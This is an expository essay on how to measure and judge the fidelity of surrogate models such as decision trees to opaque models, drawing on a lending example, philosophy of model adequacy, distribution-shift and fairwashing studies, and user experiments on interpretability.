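Kappa and F1 are still averages over everyone. A tree divides applicants into groups, one for each of its end points, and the analyst can calculate the agreement rate separately in each. Di Castro and Bertini (2019), in *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*, built a tool that displays this figure for every node, so that a user can see which rules describe the opaque model well. For the lender's tree, the 100 mismatches might fall like this:

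| Applicants | Tree's output | Number | Network agrees | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment, too little saved | Refuse | 150 | 141 | 94% |
| Missed a payment, enough saved | Approve | 150 | 111 | 74% |
| No missed payment, debts above 40% of income | Refuse | 130 | 99 | 76% |
| No missed payment, lower debts | Approve | 570 | 549 | 96% |

The overall figure of 90 per cent describes none of these groups well. More than half of the applicants belong to the last group, which is easy to imitate, and they raise the overall figure enough to obscure the two groups in which the tree is wrong about a quarter of the time. An applicant who has missed a payment but has good savings will see "approve" on the diagram, yet the network refuses 39 of the 150 such applicants.

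Groups that do not appear in the tree need the same check. If the tree matched the network for only eight of the 20 self-employed applicants in the sample, the 12 mismatches would be hard to notice among 100. The lender should choose such groups before looking at the results, because anyone who searches enough small groups will find one where the tree does badly by chance.

### What fidelity implies about accuracy

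The earlier range for the lender's tree, from 750 to 950 correct decisions, follows from a general rule. If an opaque model with two possible outputs has accuracy *A*, and the surrogate disagrees with it in a share *d* of cases, the surrogate's accuracy is between *A* − *d* and *A* + *d*. A surrogate with 95 per cent fidelity to a model that is 90 per cent accurate is therefore between 85 and 95 per cent accurate.

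The upper limit on a surrogate's accuracy is lower when the opaque model makes few mistakes. If the model is 98 per cent accurate, a surrogate that disagrees with it in 5 per cent of cases can correct its mistakes in at most 2 per cent. The surrogate must make new mistakes in at least the other 3 per cent, so its accuracy cannot exceed 97 per cent.

Two models that are each 90 per cent accurate may agree in only 80 per cent of cases. If their mistakes are independent, they agree in 82 per cent (both right in 81 per cent and both wrong in 1 per cent).

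The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models*, an article on pricing car insurance, shows how easily accuracy can be confused with fidelity. It compares XGBoost, an opaque method that combines many small trees, with a simple linear-type model trained to copy XGBoost's predictions for French motor policies. The two had nearly identical prediction errors, which the article treats as proof that the simple model can replicate the opaque one. But two models can have the same average error while overcharging different drivers. A model of the same simple type that was not trained on XGBoost's predictions also came close to XGBoost on one of the two error measures. Comparing the two sets of prices driver by driver would have tested fidelity directly.

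### How many test cases are enough

An agreement rate from a sample is an estimate of the rate over all the cases that the sample represents. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far off it can be. If *a* is the true rate and *â* the rate in *n* independently drawn test cases, then

P(|*â* − *a*| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2e<sup>−2*nt*<sup>2</sup></sup>.

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for *t* gives a margin of error at 95 per cent confidence:

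*t* = √(ln 40 / 2*n*) ≈ 1.36 / √*n*.

The test set for the diabetes tree had 174 patients, enough to estimate an agreement rate to within about 10 percentage points. Estimating it to within 2 points requires about 4,600 cases. The lender's 1,000 applicants give a margin of 4.3 points, so the tree's true fidelity could be from about 86 to 94 per cent. Margins for single groups are much wider: 11 points for a group of 150 and 30 points for the 20 self-employed applicants.

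Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for every possible rate. When the rate is near 90 per cent, the normal approximation gives a margin of about 2 points for 1,000 cases and 4.5 points for 174. Neither formula applies directly to F1, because F1 is not a simple average over cases. An F1 score for a rare label depends mostly on the few cases with that label, so it can be much less certain than the size of the test set suggests.

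Both margins also hold only if the analyst did not use the test cases to build or choose the surrogate. If she tests ten trees on the same 1,000 applicants and keeps the best, its score probably overstates its fidelity. A simple correction replaces ln 40 with ln 400, which widens the margin from 4.3 to 5.5 points.

Large samples are much easier to get for measuring fidelity than for measuring accuracy. The lender has to wait years to find out who repays, but it can run the network on 4,600 past applications in minutes. If it has too few real applications from one group, it can generate more, although it will then be measuring fidelity on generated applicants.

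### Published fidelity levels

Published fidelity figures vary widely, even within one study. In Bastani and colleagues' additional comparisons, the F1 fidelity of their trees on medical classification problems ranged from 0.842 to 0.997. Both extremes were for neural networks, one trained on prostate cancer data and the other on skin disease data, so an analyst could not have predicted fidelity from the type of opaque model alone.

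*Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) describes a surrogate for a five-layer neural network that diagnosed depression from about 33,000 health records. The surrogate was a set of if-then rules grouped by type of patient. Rival methods needed at least 20 conditions per rule to reach a fidelity of about 80 per cent. The surrogate reached it with rules that averaged ten conditions, though few people could keep even those rules in their heads.

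Fidelity is easier to reach if size does not matter. Di Castro and Bertini fitted trees of increasing depth to a neural network that assessed credit risk:

| Maximum depth | Nodes | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 101 | 0.942 |
| 8 | 203 | 0.977 |
| 10 | 291 | 0.993 |
| 12 | 319 | 0.999 |
| 14 | 325 | 1.000 |

The smallest of these trees has 50 questions. Doubling its size adds 3.5 percentage points, and the next 88 nodes add 1.6. Di Castro and Bertini do not describe a separate set of test cases, and a deep enough tree can memorise the labels it learned from, so the perfect score at the bottom may not hold for new borrowers.

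Some work from 2026 avoids choosing an intermediate fidelity threshold. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* covers methods that compress a model without altering its behaviour, which amounts to requiring 100 per cent fidelity. The language model's audit of clinical models ranked surrogates by fidelity, but even the highest-ranked one could be too unfaithful to use.

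None of these works defends a general threshold. When Lakkaraju and colleagues tuned their method, they seem to have required 85 per cent agreement and rules that covered at least 95 per cent of cases, but they gave no reason for either number. The Society of Actuaries article states that there is no clear definition of a good surrogate and that measuring one takes judgement. Sullivan's probabilistic rule for idealisations does not set a value for its threshold *t*.

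### What "a reasonable degree" could mean

Páez gives no number either. He holds that how much understanding is sufficient depends on what the users need, and that this can justify a very simple surrogate even if it is somewhat less accurate. He draws on the work of two philosophers, Catherine Elgin and Wendy Parker, which gives the phrase "a reasonable degree" more content.

According to de Regt's (2018) review of Elgin's book *True Enough*, she thinks a claim that isn't strictly true is still acceptable if it is "close enough to the truth". De Regt asks "true enough for what?" and answers that it depends on the purpose. Astronomers can treat each planet as a single point when they calculate orbits, but a geologist studying a planet could not.

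Elgin (2020) explains in *Replies* that accepting a claim means being willing to reason and act on it, which does not require believing it. Scientists may use a false model wherever its divergence from the truth does not matter, provided they know that it is false. She also warns that such claims cannot be combined or applied in other contexts as freely as truths can. Physicists sometimes treat an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid and sometimes as having a rigid shell, but the two descriptions make no sense together. Similarly, two of the lender's possible trees could each be true enough for advising applicants, but combining a rule from one with a rule from the other could lead to a conclusion that neither tree supports.

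Under Elgin's standard, the lender must ask whether the tree's errors matter, but the standard doesn't include a way to find out. Parker (2020) is more specific in *Model Evaluation*. She considers a model adequate for a purpose, in a certain type of use, if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. How likely success must be depends partly on how important the purpose is. Whether users succeed depends on the target, the user, the method of use, the circumstances and the goal together. A very accurate set of equations can therefore fail to explain anything if its users cannot find the relevant information in it. By this standard, adding questions to the lender's tree could make it less adequate for the lender's purpose even if it raised the tree's fidelity.

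One of Parker's examples is a model of the Rhine delta that Dutch researchers built to compare water policies. Among other things, they checked whether the model correctly placed several important lakes above or below the water level at which serious damage begins. They did not require the smallest possible error in every water level. An error of a few centimetres could be serious near the damage threshold but harmless far from it.

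The same model can also be adequate for one purpose and not for another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming but not when estimating certain other quantities. Weil (1983), in *What is an Adequate Model?*, contrasted two traditions. Classical statisticians look for a level of fit below which a model is invalid, whatever its use, while decision theorists judge a model by its value to someone making a choice. Parker's view belongs to the second tradition, and it implies that no single percentage could be the right threshold for all surrogates.

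### Deriving a threshold from a decision

A decision can supply the missing number. Suppose an applicant uses the lender's tree to decide whether to apply. A refused application costs her £60 in fees and time, and an approved one leaves her £240 better off than her next best option. If *q* is the chance that the network approves people in her group, applying is worthwhile when

240*q* > 60(1 − *q*),

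which means when *q* is above 20 per cent. A "refuse" on the tree is therefore good advice only if the network refuses at least 80 per cent of the group. An "approve" is good advice to apply as long as the network approves at least 20 per cent.

In general, if a wasted application costs *C* and a missed loan costs *V*, the required fidelity is *V*/(*V* + *C*) for a group labelled "refuse" and *C*/(*V* + *C*) for a group labelled "approve". The two thresholds add up to 100 per cent, so they are equal only when *C* equals *V*.

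By this test, the group that missed a payment but has enough savings passes easily, although its fidelity of 74 per cent is the lowest in the tree. The group with no missed payments and high debts fails despite a fidelity of 76 per cent, because the network approves 31 of these 130 people and the tree's advice would discourage all of them from applying. A single threshold of 75 per cent would have kept this harmful advice and rejected the useful advice for the first group.

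The lender should also consider what applicants would do without the tree. If all 1,000 applied, they would gain £150 on average. If they followed the tree, the average would be £154.80, so the tree as a whole helps. If the high-debt group ignored the tree and applied, the average would rise to £156.30. The lender could replace "refuse" with "uncertain" for that group, or have the analyst look for another question to divide it.

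With 130 people, the margin of sampling error for the high-debt group is about 12 points, so its true fidelity could be above or below 80 per cent. If the observed rate stayed at 76 per cent, the analyst would need about 1,250 applicants from this group to be confident that its fidelity was below the threshold. For the group with missed payments and low savings, 150 people are enough, because the observed rate of 94 per cent minus the margin of 11 points is still above 80 per cent. Parker calls this direct testing, and notes that its strength depends on the size of the sample and on whether the sample is drawn at random from the intended uses.

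The same tree can need very different fidelity thresholds for different decisions. An applicant might rely on "approve" to put down a £2,000 deposit on a car before she has the loan. If committing early saves her only £100, she needs a fidelity of 2,000/2,100, or about 95 per cent. The 74 per cent group is far below this threshold, and the 96 per cent group is too close to it for a sample of 570 to show whether the group's true fidelity is high enough.

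A regulator looking for an unlawful criterion that alters 20 decisions in 1,000 needs a fidelity above 98 per cent, because at 98 per cent the tree could differ from the network on all 20. Even that would not be sufficient, because the tree could match some of those decisions by using other inputs. An engineer looking for faults can accept much lower fidelity, because she can test any suspicious rule directly on the network, as Bastani and colleagues did with the nail infections, and a false lead takes her perhaps an hour to check.

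How much an error matters is partly a value judgement. Elgin mentions Blackstone's ratio, which shapes the rules of evidence in American courts and holds that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be convicted. She does not think courts are a good model for purely intellectual inquiry, but applicants and lenders, like courts, have practical aims, and one kind of error can be much worse for them than another. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, argue that judging models by their adequacy for a purpose can take such values into account if the assessment includes the practical goals themselves.

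The lender must also decide whose costs to use. For an applicant whom no other lender will accept, a missed loan might cost £2,000 instead of £240. The threshold for "refuse" would then be 97 per cent, and she should apply even if she is in the group with 94 per cent fidelity. Wallis (2026) argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that adequacy for purpose can be a poor way to evaluate models of data when different people produce and use the data. A lender that publishes its tree has the same difficulty, because it cannot foresee every use. It can still print the counts beside each output, such as "the network refused 141 of 150 people in this group", so that readers can apply their own costs.

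## Testing the surrogate beyond the data it was checked on

The lender's counts come from 1,000 past applicants, so they are a guide to future applicants only if the two populations are alike. Every fidelity figure, whichever measure it uses, belongs to an input distribution. If a population consists of several groups, with shares *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and the two models agree at rates *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> and so on within them, then

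overall fidelity = *w*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + …

Overall fidelity can therefore change even when neither model does. The four groups in the lender's tree contained 150, 150, 130 and 570 applicants. Suppose a recession changes these numbers to 250, 250, 200 and 300. Even if the agreement rate within each group stays the same, overall fidelity falls from 90 to 86 per cent.

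The same weighting can make a surrogate look more accurate than it is near the cases that matter most. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted local surrogates around 50 points where a small neural network was almost undecided between two outputs. The mean squared disagreement was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood of each point but 0.109 close to the point. Only 4.3 per cent of the test cases were that close, so they had little effect on the average.

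Testing the surrogate on new applicants from the same population doesn't show how well it would work on a different population. *Learning from learning machines* (Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes generalisation, success on new data of the same kind, from extrapolation, success on data of a different kind. Epicycles, the circles upon circles that early astronomers fitted to the paths of the planets, predicted well in their time but failed on new kinds of data unless astronomers added more, whereas Newton's laws remained valid far beyond the observations that led to them.

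### Two inputs that come apart

A surrogate can match its target perfectly without using any of the same inputs. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, give an example with two inputs that are always equal in the original data. The opaque model outputs "yes" when the second input is at least zero, and the surrogate outputs "yes" when the first is. Their outputs always match on that data, but would match only half the time if the inputs became independent and each was negative half the time.

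Something similar could happen to the lender. Suppose that, for applicants who have missed a payment, the network ignores savings and approves only homeowners. Homeowners usually have more savings, so the tree's question about savings is a fairly good substitute for one about homeownership, and the two models agree on 252 of these 300 applicants. The lender then publishes the tree. Of the 150 people with too little saved, 100 build up their savings and apply again, but 94 of them still rent, so the network rejects them.

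| Applicants who missed a payment | Tree's output | Renters (network refuses) | Homeowners (network approves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: too little saved | Refuse | 141 | 9 |
| Before: enough saved | Approve | 39 | 111 |
| After: too little saved | Refuse | 47 | 3 |
| After: enough saved | Approve | 133 | 117 |

The number of matches falls from 252 to 164, or from 84 to 55 per cent. Over all 1,000 applicants, fidelity falls only from 90 to 81 per cent. It could not have fallen below 80, because changing 100 applications can remove at most 100 matches. But among the 100 people who followed the tree's advice, the outputs now match for only six.

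Testing on a random sample of past applicants would not have revealed the problem, because savings and home ownership were correlated among them. The earlier test of raising savings alone would have exposed it, since the network's output would never have changed.

Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani prove that fidelity can limit the surrogate's error in this kind of experiment. Suppose the surrogate's output stays within *ε* of the opaque model's on average, even after the worst change from a permitted set of small input changes. Then a permitted change to a single input moves the two outputs by amounts that differ by at most 2*ε* on average. This allows for a gap of *ε* between the outputs before the change and another *ε* after it. Ordinary fidelity limits only the gap before the change.

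They also tested surrogates of a five-layer neural network on real shifts, building each surrogate from records of one place and testing it on records of another. The records covered defendants from two states, pupils from two school districts and patients from two Californian counties. With three standard methods, fidelity fell by 12 to 23 per cent of its original value. One set of rules matched the network for 75 per cent of defendants in the first state but only 59 per cent in the second.

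Surrogates that Lakkaraju and colleagues trained to withstand the worst permitted change lost at most about 7 per cent of their fidelity. But a single set of rules trained this way matched the opaque model's predictions for only 64 per cent of defendants in the first state and 61 per cent in the second, which was 11 points lower than the standard rules in the first state and two points higher in the second. The trade-off was much better for the pupils, with 65 and 63 per cent for the rules trained this way and 66 and 51 per cent for the standard rules. Only collections of several simple models kept both figures high on all three data sets, and these are harder to read than one small model.

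Fidelity can also stay the same while the opaque model's predictions become less accurate. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict Californian house prices, leaving out the areas with the lowest and highest incomes, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's fidelity (R²) was about 0.65 on areas like those in training but only 0.29 on the poorest tenth. On the richest tenth, fidelity was again about 0.65, but the network's typical error was nearly 80 per cent larger than usual, and the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did. Monitoring only fidelity would therefore have revealed the problem in the poorest areas but not the one in the richest.

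### Balanced brackets

The most detailed experiment on this problem uses a task with known right answers. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on sequences of balanced brackets such as ([]){}. The sequences used 20 types of bracket, with at most 10 brackets open at once (a nesting depth of 10). A closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket that is still open, which may be a long way back. The researchers scored only closing brackets at least 10 positions from the opening brackets they match.

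The transformers were trained on 200,000 sequences and then tested on three kinds of new sequence. They were perfect on sequences with a familiar pattern of opening and closing brackets but different bracket types, almost perfect on those with an unfamiliar pattern, and right about 75 per cent of the time on those with deeper nesting than any in training.

Each transformer had two layers. The first seemed to work out the nesting depth at each position, and the second used the depth to find the bracket that needed closing. In the second layer, each position has a query and a key, both lists of 32 numbers. The layer compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions and gives the most weight, or attention, to the positions that fit best. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways:

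- They reduced the queries and keys to the few dimensions along which they varied most in 1,000 training sequences.
- They sorted the queries and keys from the same sequences into clusters, and replaced each one with the centre of its nearest cluster.
- They gave all the attention to the single best-fitting position instead of spreading it out. This method, called one-hot attention, does not depend on any data.

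With only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100 per cent of the time on familiar patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, it often differed from the original, which was still almost always right. The agreement on familiar patterns therefore did not show that those four dimensions contained everything the layer used. Clustering produced the same kind of gap, so both methods made the transformer look worse at handling new patterns than it was.

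The errors suggest that this happened because the simplified versions preserved coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lost some of the finer differences between depths. The coarse information was enough for the familiar patterns, which were all short. In the test with deeper nesting, an eight-dimensional version made much the same mistakes as the original at shallow depths but failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

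One-hot attention had the opposite fault. It matched the original closely on both familiar and unfamiliar patterns, but it was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting. The original sometimes gave the most attention to the right bracket and still made a mistake, because it also gave some attention to others. One-hot attention removed that interference, so anyone who used it to predict how the original would handle deep nesting would have overestimated the original's accuracy.

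Friedman and colleagues then tried a more practical task, predicting the next character in computer code. They trained larger transformers, with four layers of four attention heads (units that each perform their own version of the matching step), on Java functions. They reduced the dimensions of one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only cases that the original model got right. Agreement was consistently higher on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. Deeper nesting in Java functions made no clear difference, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

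The gap between languages was largest for tasks that need an exact rule, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the function. It was smaller for spaces and standard keywords. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. This head seemed to copy names from earlier in the text, and copying them in an unfamiliar language apparently took more dimensions.

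Friedman and colleagues conclude that researchers should test simplified accounts of a model on data unlike the data used to build them. They think including unfamiliar cases when fitting the simplification might help, but it may still drop a feature that matters only in rare cases because that feature varies too little. Their models were small, and they changed only one component at a time. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a similar pattern for explanations of two language models, where larger shifts in the data caused larger losses of faithfulness.

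### Misleading surrogates with high fidelity

A company may have a motive to choose a surrogate that makes its opaque model look fair. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) use the term for giving people the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They trained a random forest on American census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The share of people it labelled as high earners differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. They found a rule list that matched the forest's predictions for 90.8 per cent of people but reduced the difference between men and women to 5.8 points. An auditing tool ranked gender as the forest's second most important input and the rule list's least important.

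Suppose the lender's network approves 385 of 500 men and 315 of 500 women, a gap of 14 points. A surrogate could approve 350 of each and still match the network's decisions on 930 of the 1,000 applicants. An analyst might end up with such a surrogate by accident, since several trees can have similar fidelity but different approval rates.

Checking fidelity on new people does not reveal that a surrogate understates its target's unfairness. In a follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that, on four data sets, linear-type surrogates could have less than half the unfairness of their targets. These surrogates' fidelity was above 90 per cent on three of the data sets and above 81 per cent on the fourth, which contained criminal records from Florida. They did about as well on people whose data the researchers had not used to build them. Fidelity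 also often stayed high when surrogates were compared with other opaque models. One surrogate matched the neural network it was built to imitate for 95 per cent of people and three other models for 93 to 95 per cent.

Aïvodji and colleagues suggest examining the range of unfairness among high-fidelity surrogates. If some have a large gap between groups and others have almost none, a small gap in one surrogate is poor evidence about the opaque model. The range was wider for the census data than for the Florida records, where misleading surrogates were also harder to find. Aïvodji and colleagues also suspect that misleading surrogates may have unusually low fidelity in certain subgroups, but they did not test this.

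People have drawn the wrong conclusion from such surrogates. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 41 law students whether they would trust a model enough to use it for bail decisions. The model used race and gender but not earlier time in jail or earlier failures to appear in court, both of which the students considered relevant. Each student saw either the model's actual rules or one of three surrogates.

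| What students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and the two relevant facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with only the two relevant facts | 98.2% | 88% |

The differences in fidelity are far too small to explain the differences in trust. The reasons students gave were mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the explanations, even though the instructions had warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. With only about ten students in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between one in ten and nearly nine in ten is too large to attribute to chance.

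A surrogate can leave out race and keep its fidelity because other inputs, such as a postcode, often carry much of the same information. A reader therefore can't infer from the missing input whether the opaque model uses race. Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students explore the model interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted it. Six people are too few to show that interaction solves the problem, but they could ask the right questions.

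### Checks before relying on a surrogate

The lender can do these checks as long as it can run both models on inputs it chooses. It should repeat them whenever it retrains the network or its mix of applicants changes.

- Test on shifted data. The analyst can build the tree from one region's applicants and test it on another's, or build it from last year's and test it on this year's. If she generates cases, she must make sure that they are possible. When Burger added random noise to five numerical inputs from census records, about 73 per cent of the results contained impossible values, mostly negative capital gains or losses. Preserving the correlations between inputs did not help, but resampling similar real records produced no impossible values.
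- Test subgroups chosen in advance, including people close to the tree's dividing lines. For each subgroup, the analyst should compare the two models' approval rates as well as their agreement. If the network approves 63 per cent of women and the tree approves 70 per cent, the tree understates how often the network refuses women.
- Change one input at a time in both models and compare the effects. This should include inputs that the tree leaves out, above all sensitive ones such as gender, because a minimalist idealisation, as Sullivan describes it, may remove or distort only factors that make no difference. If changing gender alone has no effect, the network may still be using a substitute for it, so the analyst also needs the approval rates from the previous check.
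- Build several surrogates independently, with different samples and different families of models, and compare what they imply. In Burger's tests, merely drawing a new sample changed the most important input in 8 per cent of local surrogates, with no change in average fidelity. Where the lender's surrogates disagree about an input, the analyst should experiment on the network. Where they disagree about fairness, she should measure the network's own decisions and not use any surrogate as evidence.

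## Testing whether people understand the opaque model through it

The lender could complete all of these checks without showing the tree to any applicant, but Páez's second condition requires a test with people. He treats a model as transparent to a particular person once that person grasps how its outputs depend on its inputs.

### Why the form of a model is not enough

Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, gives different reasons why researchers regard linear formulas and small decision trees as easy to understand. In a linear formula, a given change in an input has the same effect everywhere. If another £1,000 in savings adds two points to one applicant's score, it adds two points to everyone's, so a reader who knows how the formula behaves at one point knows how it behaves at all of them. A tree lacks this regularity, so knowing how it behaves on one branch doesn't help a reader predict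 how it behaves on another. Readers have to start at the top, see how the questions divide applicants into groups, and look up the output for each group.

According to Räz, a model is harder to understand when it has more inputs, when it is larger, when the effect of a single input is less regular, and when inputs interact in more complicated ways. These factors do not add up to a single score. A small decision tree can contain elaborate interactions and still be easy to follow, because each interaction is a series of yes-or-no questions. Size still matters, because a tree of unlimited size can fit any finite set of records perfectly, however irregular.

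### Understanding as an ability

Páez draws on three philosophers of science to decide whether someone understands a model. Petri Ylikoski argues that when we judge someone's understanding, we are judging what they can do, and need not guess at the picture in their head. He and Jaakko Kuorikoski hold that people who understand a system can tell what would have happened if things had been different, and how to bring about a change they want. Henk de Regt also treats understanding as a skill in using what one knows. On this view, an applicant who can recite the tree's three questions but cannot work out whether more savings would change her result has memorised the tree without understanding it.

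On this account, researchers can test understanding by asking people to predict the output for a new case, to say how a change in the input would affect it, or to find cases where the output is wrong. None of these tasks is conclusive alone, but success at several is better evidence. Someone can predict an output by following the branches mechanically, and a doctor may spot a medical error without knowing how the model produced it.

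### The diabetes study

Bastani and colleagues tested the diabetes tree on 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. Each student was given five questions about each of two surrogates of the same random forest, the tree with 31 nodes and a list of eight rules with a default at the end. The questions came in a random order, and students skipped any they could not answer in a minute or two.

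The questions came in pairs, and the researchers adapted them so that each had one correct answer. One asked whether patients over 50 (over 53 for the rule list) who were otherwise healthy and took no medication were at high risk. Another asked which group of patients a hospital should choose for a stop-smoking programme if it wanted to reduce diabetes.

The students did better with the tree, although it was much larger, and the difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02). Bastani and colleagues show the average scores only in a chart, but they report the percentages for the question students struggled with most. It required them to see that only the first three rules in the list mattered for patients on arthritis medication. 65 per cent got it right, compared with 91 per cent for the matching question about the tree. Many students kept applying rules further down the list after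 one had determined the output.

The same students also answered three questions about surrogates of a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. On these questions, the difference between a 15-node tree and a set of rules was not significant.

The *p*-value for the diabetes questions accounts for variation among the students, but the comparison rests on one tree, one rule list and five pairs of questions that were not quite identical. A different tree from the same forest might have been harder to read. No students answered without a surrogate, so the study does not measure how much either surrogate helped beyond what students could have guessed.

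The choice of participants matters more for Páez than for Bastani and colleagues, who wanted to help data scientists check a model and so sensibly recruited machine-learning students. Páez wants toy surrogates to help non-experts, and says that patients would benefit most from the diabetes tree. In a later draft, Bastani and colleagues concede that their sample was fairly small and highly specialised. The study included no patients, so Páez's best example of a toy surrogate has not met his second condition for the people he most wants it to help.

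### From the surrogate to the opaque model

The questions in the diabetes study began "According to the decision tree" or "According to the rule list", and the researchers marked the answers against the surrogate. A student could therefore get full marks and still be wrong about the forest.

Bastani and colleagues recognised this and checked their answer key against the forest for four of the five questions. When a question asked for a prediction, they found the forest's most common output for patients of the kind described. When it asked about an intervention, such as getting smokers to quit, they calculated whether it would lower the forest's average output. The tree's answers matched the forest's on all four questions, and the rule list's matched on three. Four questions are a weak test, though, because a surrogate that answers 80 per cent of such questions correctly would get all four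 right about 41 per cent of the time.

Lakkaraju and colleagues also marked answers against the surrogate. They showed 33 people one of three rule-based surrogates of their depression network and asked five questions about it. With the researchers' own two-level rules, people answered 94.5 per cent of questions correctly and averaged 160 seconds per question. With ordinary rule sets the figures were 89.2 per cent and 231 seconds, and with rule lists 83.7 per cent and 369 seconds. One question asked whether participants could be "absolutely sure" that a 65-year-old woman was healthy. Yes might be correct according to the surrogate, but the network's output for her could still be "depression".

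Two kinds of error can therefore separate a reader from the opaque model. The reader can misread the surrogate, and the surrogate can differ from its target. If *r* is the share of cases that the reader gets right about the surrogate and *a* is the surrogate's fidelity, the reader is sure to match the opaque model only in a share

*r* + *a* − 1

of cases. Suppose a reader is right about the surrogate 90 per cent of the time and its fidelity is 85 per cent. Out of 100 cases, she misreads 10 and the surrogate differs from its target on 15. If these are all different cases, she is wrong about the opaque model in 25, so she is assured of matching it in only 75.

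She may do better, because with only two possible outputs, misreading the surrogate when it is wrong produces the right answer. If all 10 misreadings fell among the 15 mismatches, she would match the opaque model in 95 cases. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, the figure would be 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15, or 78 per cent. A researcher who reports only her 90 per cent score on the surrogate does not show how often she would match the opaque model.

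### Experiments with tables, rules, trees and formulas

Only 36 of the 117 papers on counterfactual explanations in Keane and colleagues' survey included user studies. Older work on simple models does not point to one best format. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2011 study by Huysmans and colleagues in which people judging credit applications preferred decision tables and were more accurate with them than with other kinds of model. In a 1992 study of games, however, people preferred trees to tables.

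Lage and colleagues asked which kinds of complexity make a set of rules hard to use. To rule out prior knowledge, they wrote rules about the food and medicine that suited imaginary aliens. Participants made a recommendation from the rules, checked someone else's, or decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change the recommendation. Newly defined concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did in all three tasks, for both food and medicine. For the lender, this suggests that defining a term such as "debt ratio" could hinder applicants more than asking about savings twice.

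Slack, Friedler and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) that the six alien experiments, with 900 participants in all, found no significant link between complexity and accuracy. People did take longer over complicated rules, which a test that records only correct answers would miss.

In their experiment, Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online, all of whom had at least finished high school. Each participant worked out the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear-type formula) and a very small neural network, and then said what each output would be after a small change to one input. The inputs had meaningless names such as *a* and *b*. The results cover the 930 people who passed a simple arithmetic check and said they had really tried.

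| Model | Right about the output | Right after the change | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would have been right half the time on each question. Trees were clearly the easiest, but more than a third of people who were given a tree still got at least one of two questions wrong. Logistic regression, which researchers usually count as transparent, was not significantly easier to calculate than the network. The network had only three units in its middle layer. Participants could do its arithmetic step by step, although some took more than half an hour.

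If applicants read the lender's tree correctly only 77 per cent of the time, and their errors were unrelated to the tree's, they would match the network in about 72 per cent of cases. Someone who ignored the tree and always answered "approve" would match the network in 70 per cent. Applicants would probably do better, because Slack and colleagues set no limit on the depth of their trees and used meaningless inputs. But misreading can remove most of the value of a tree with 90 per cent fidelity.

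Showing people how a model works can even make it harder for them to predict what it will do. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some participants could see its arithmetic. Everyone saw the same apartments, and all versions of the formula gave the same predictions for every apartment but one.

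Participants predicted a formula's output best when it had two inputs and they could see it. In the first two experiments, they did worst when they could see a formula with eight inputs, even though this gave them more information than seeing only its predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra detail overwhelmed participants. The researchers noticed this pattern only after running the experiments, but it appeared in both.

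The number of inputs may matter less for other tasks. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) reports no evidence that this number affected people's ability to tell which of two models was more accurate.

### Noticing mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether people would notice when the formula was badly wrong. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. Participants who could see this arithmetic were worse at correcting the error, staying closer to the inflated price than those who could not.

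The later experiments suggest that these participants had overlooked how odd the apartment was. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the formula, those who could see its arithmetic corrected the formula's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out the unusual apartments, the disadvantage of seeing the arithmetic almost disappeared.

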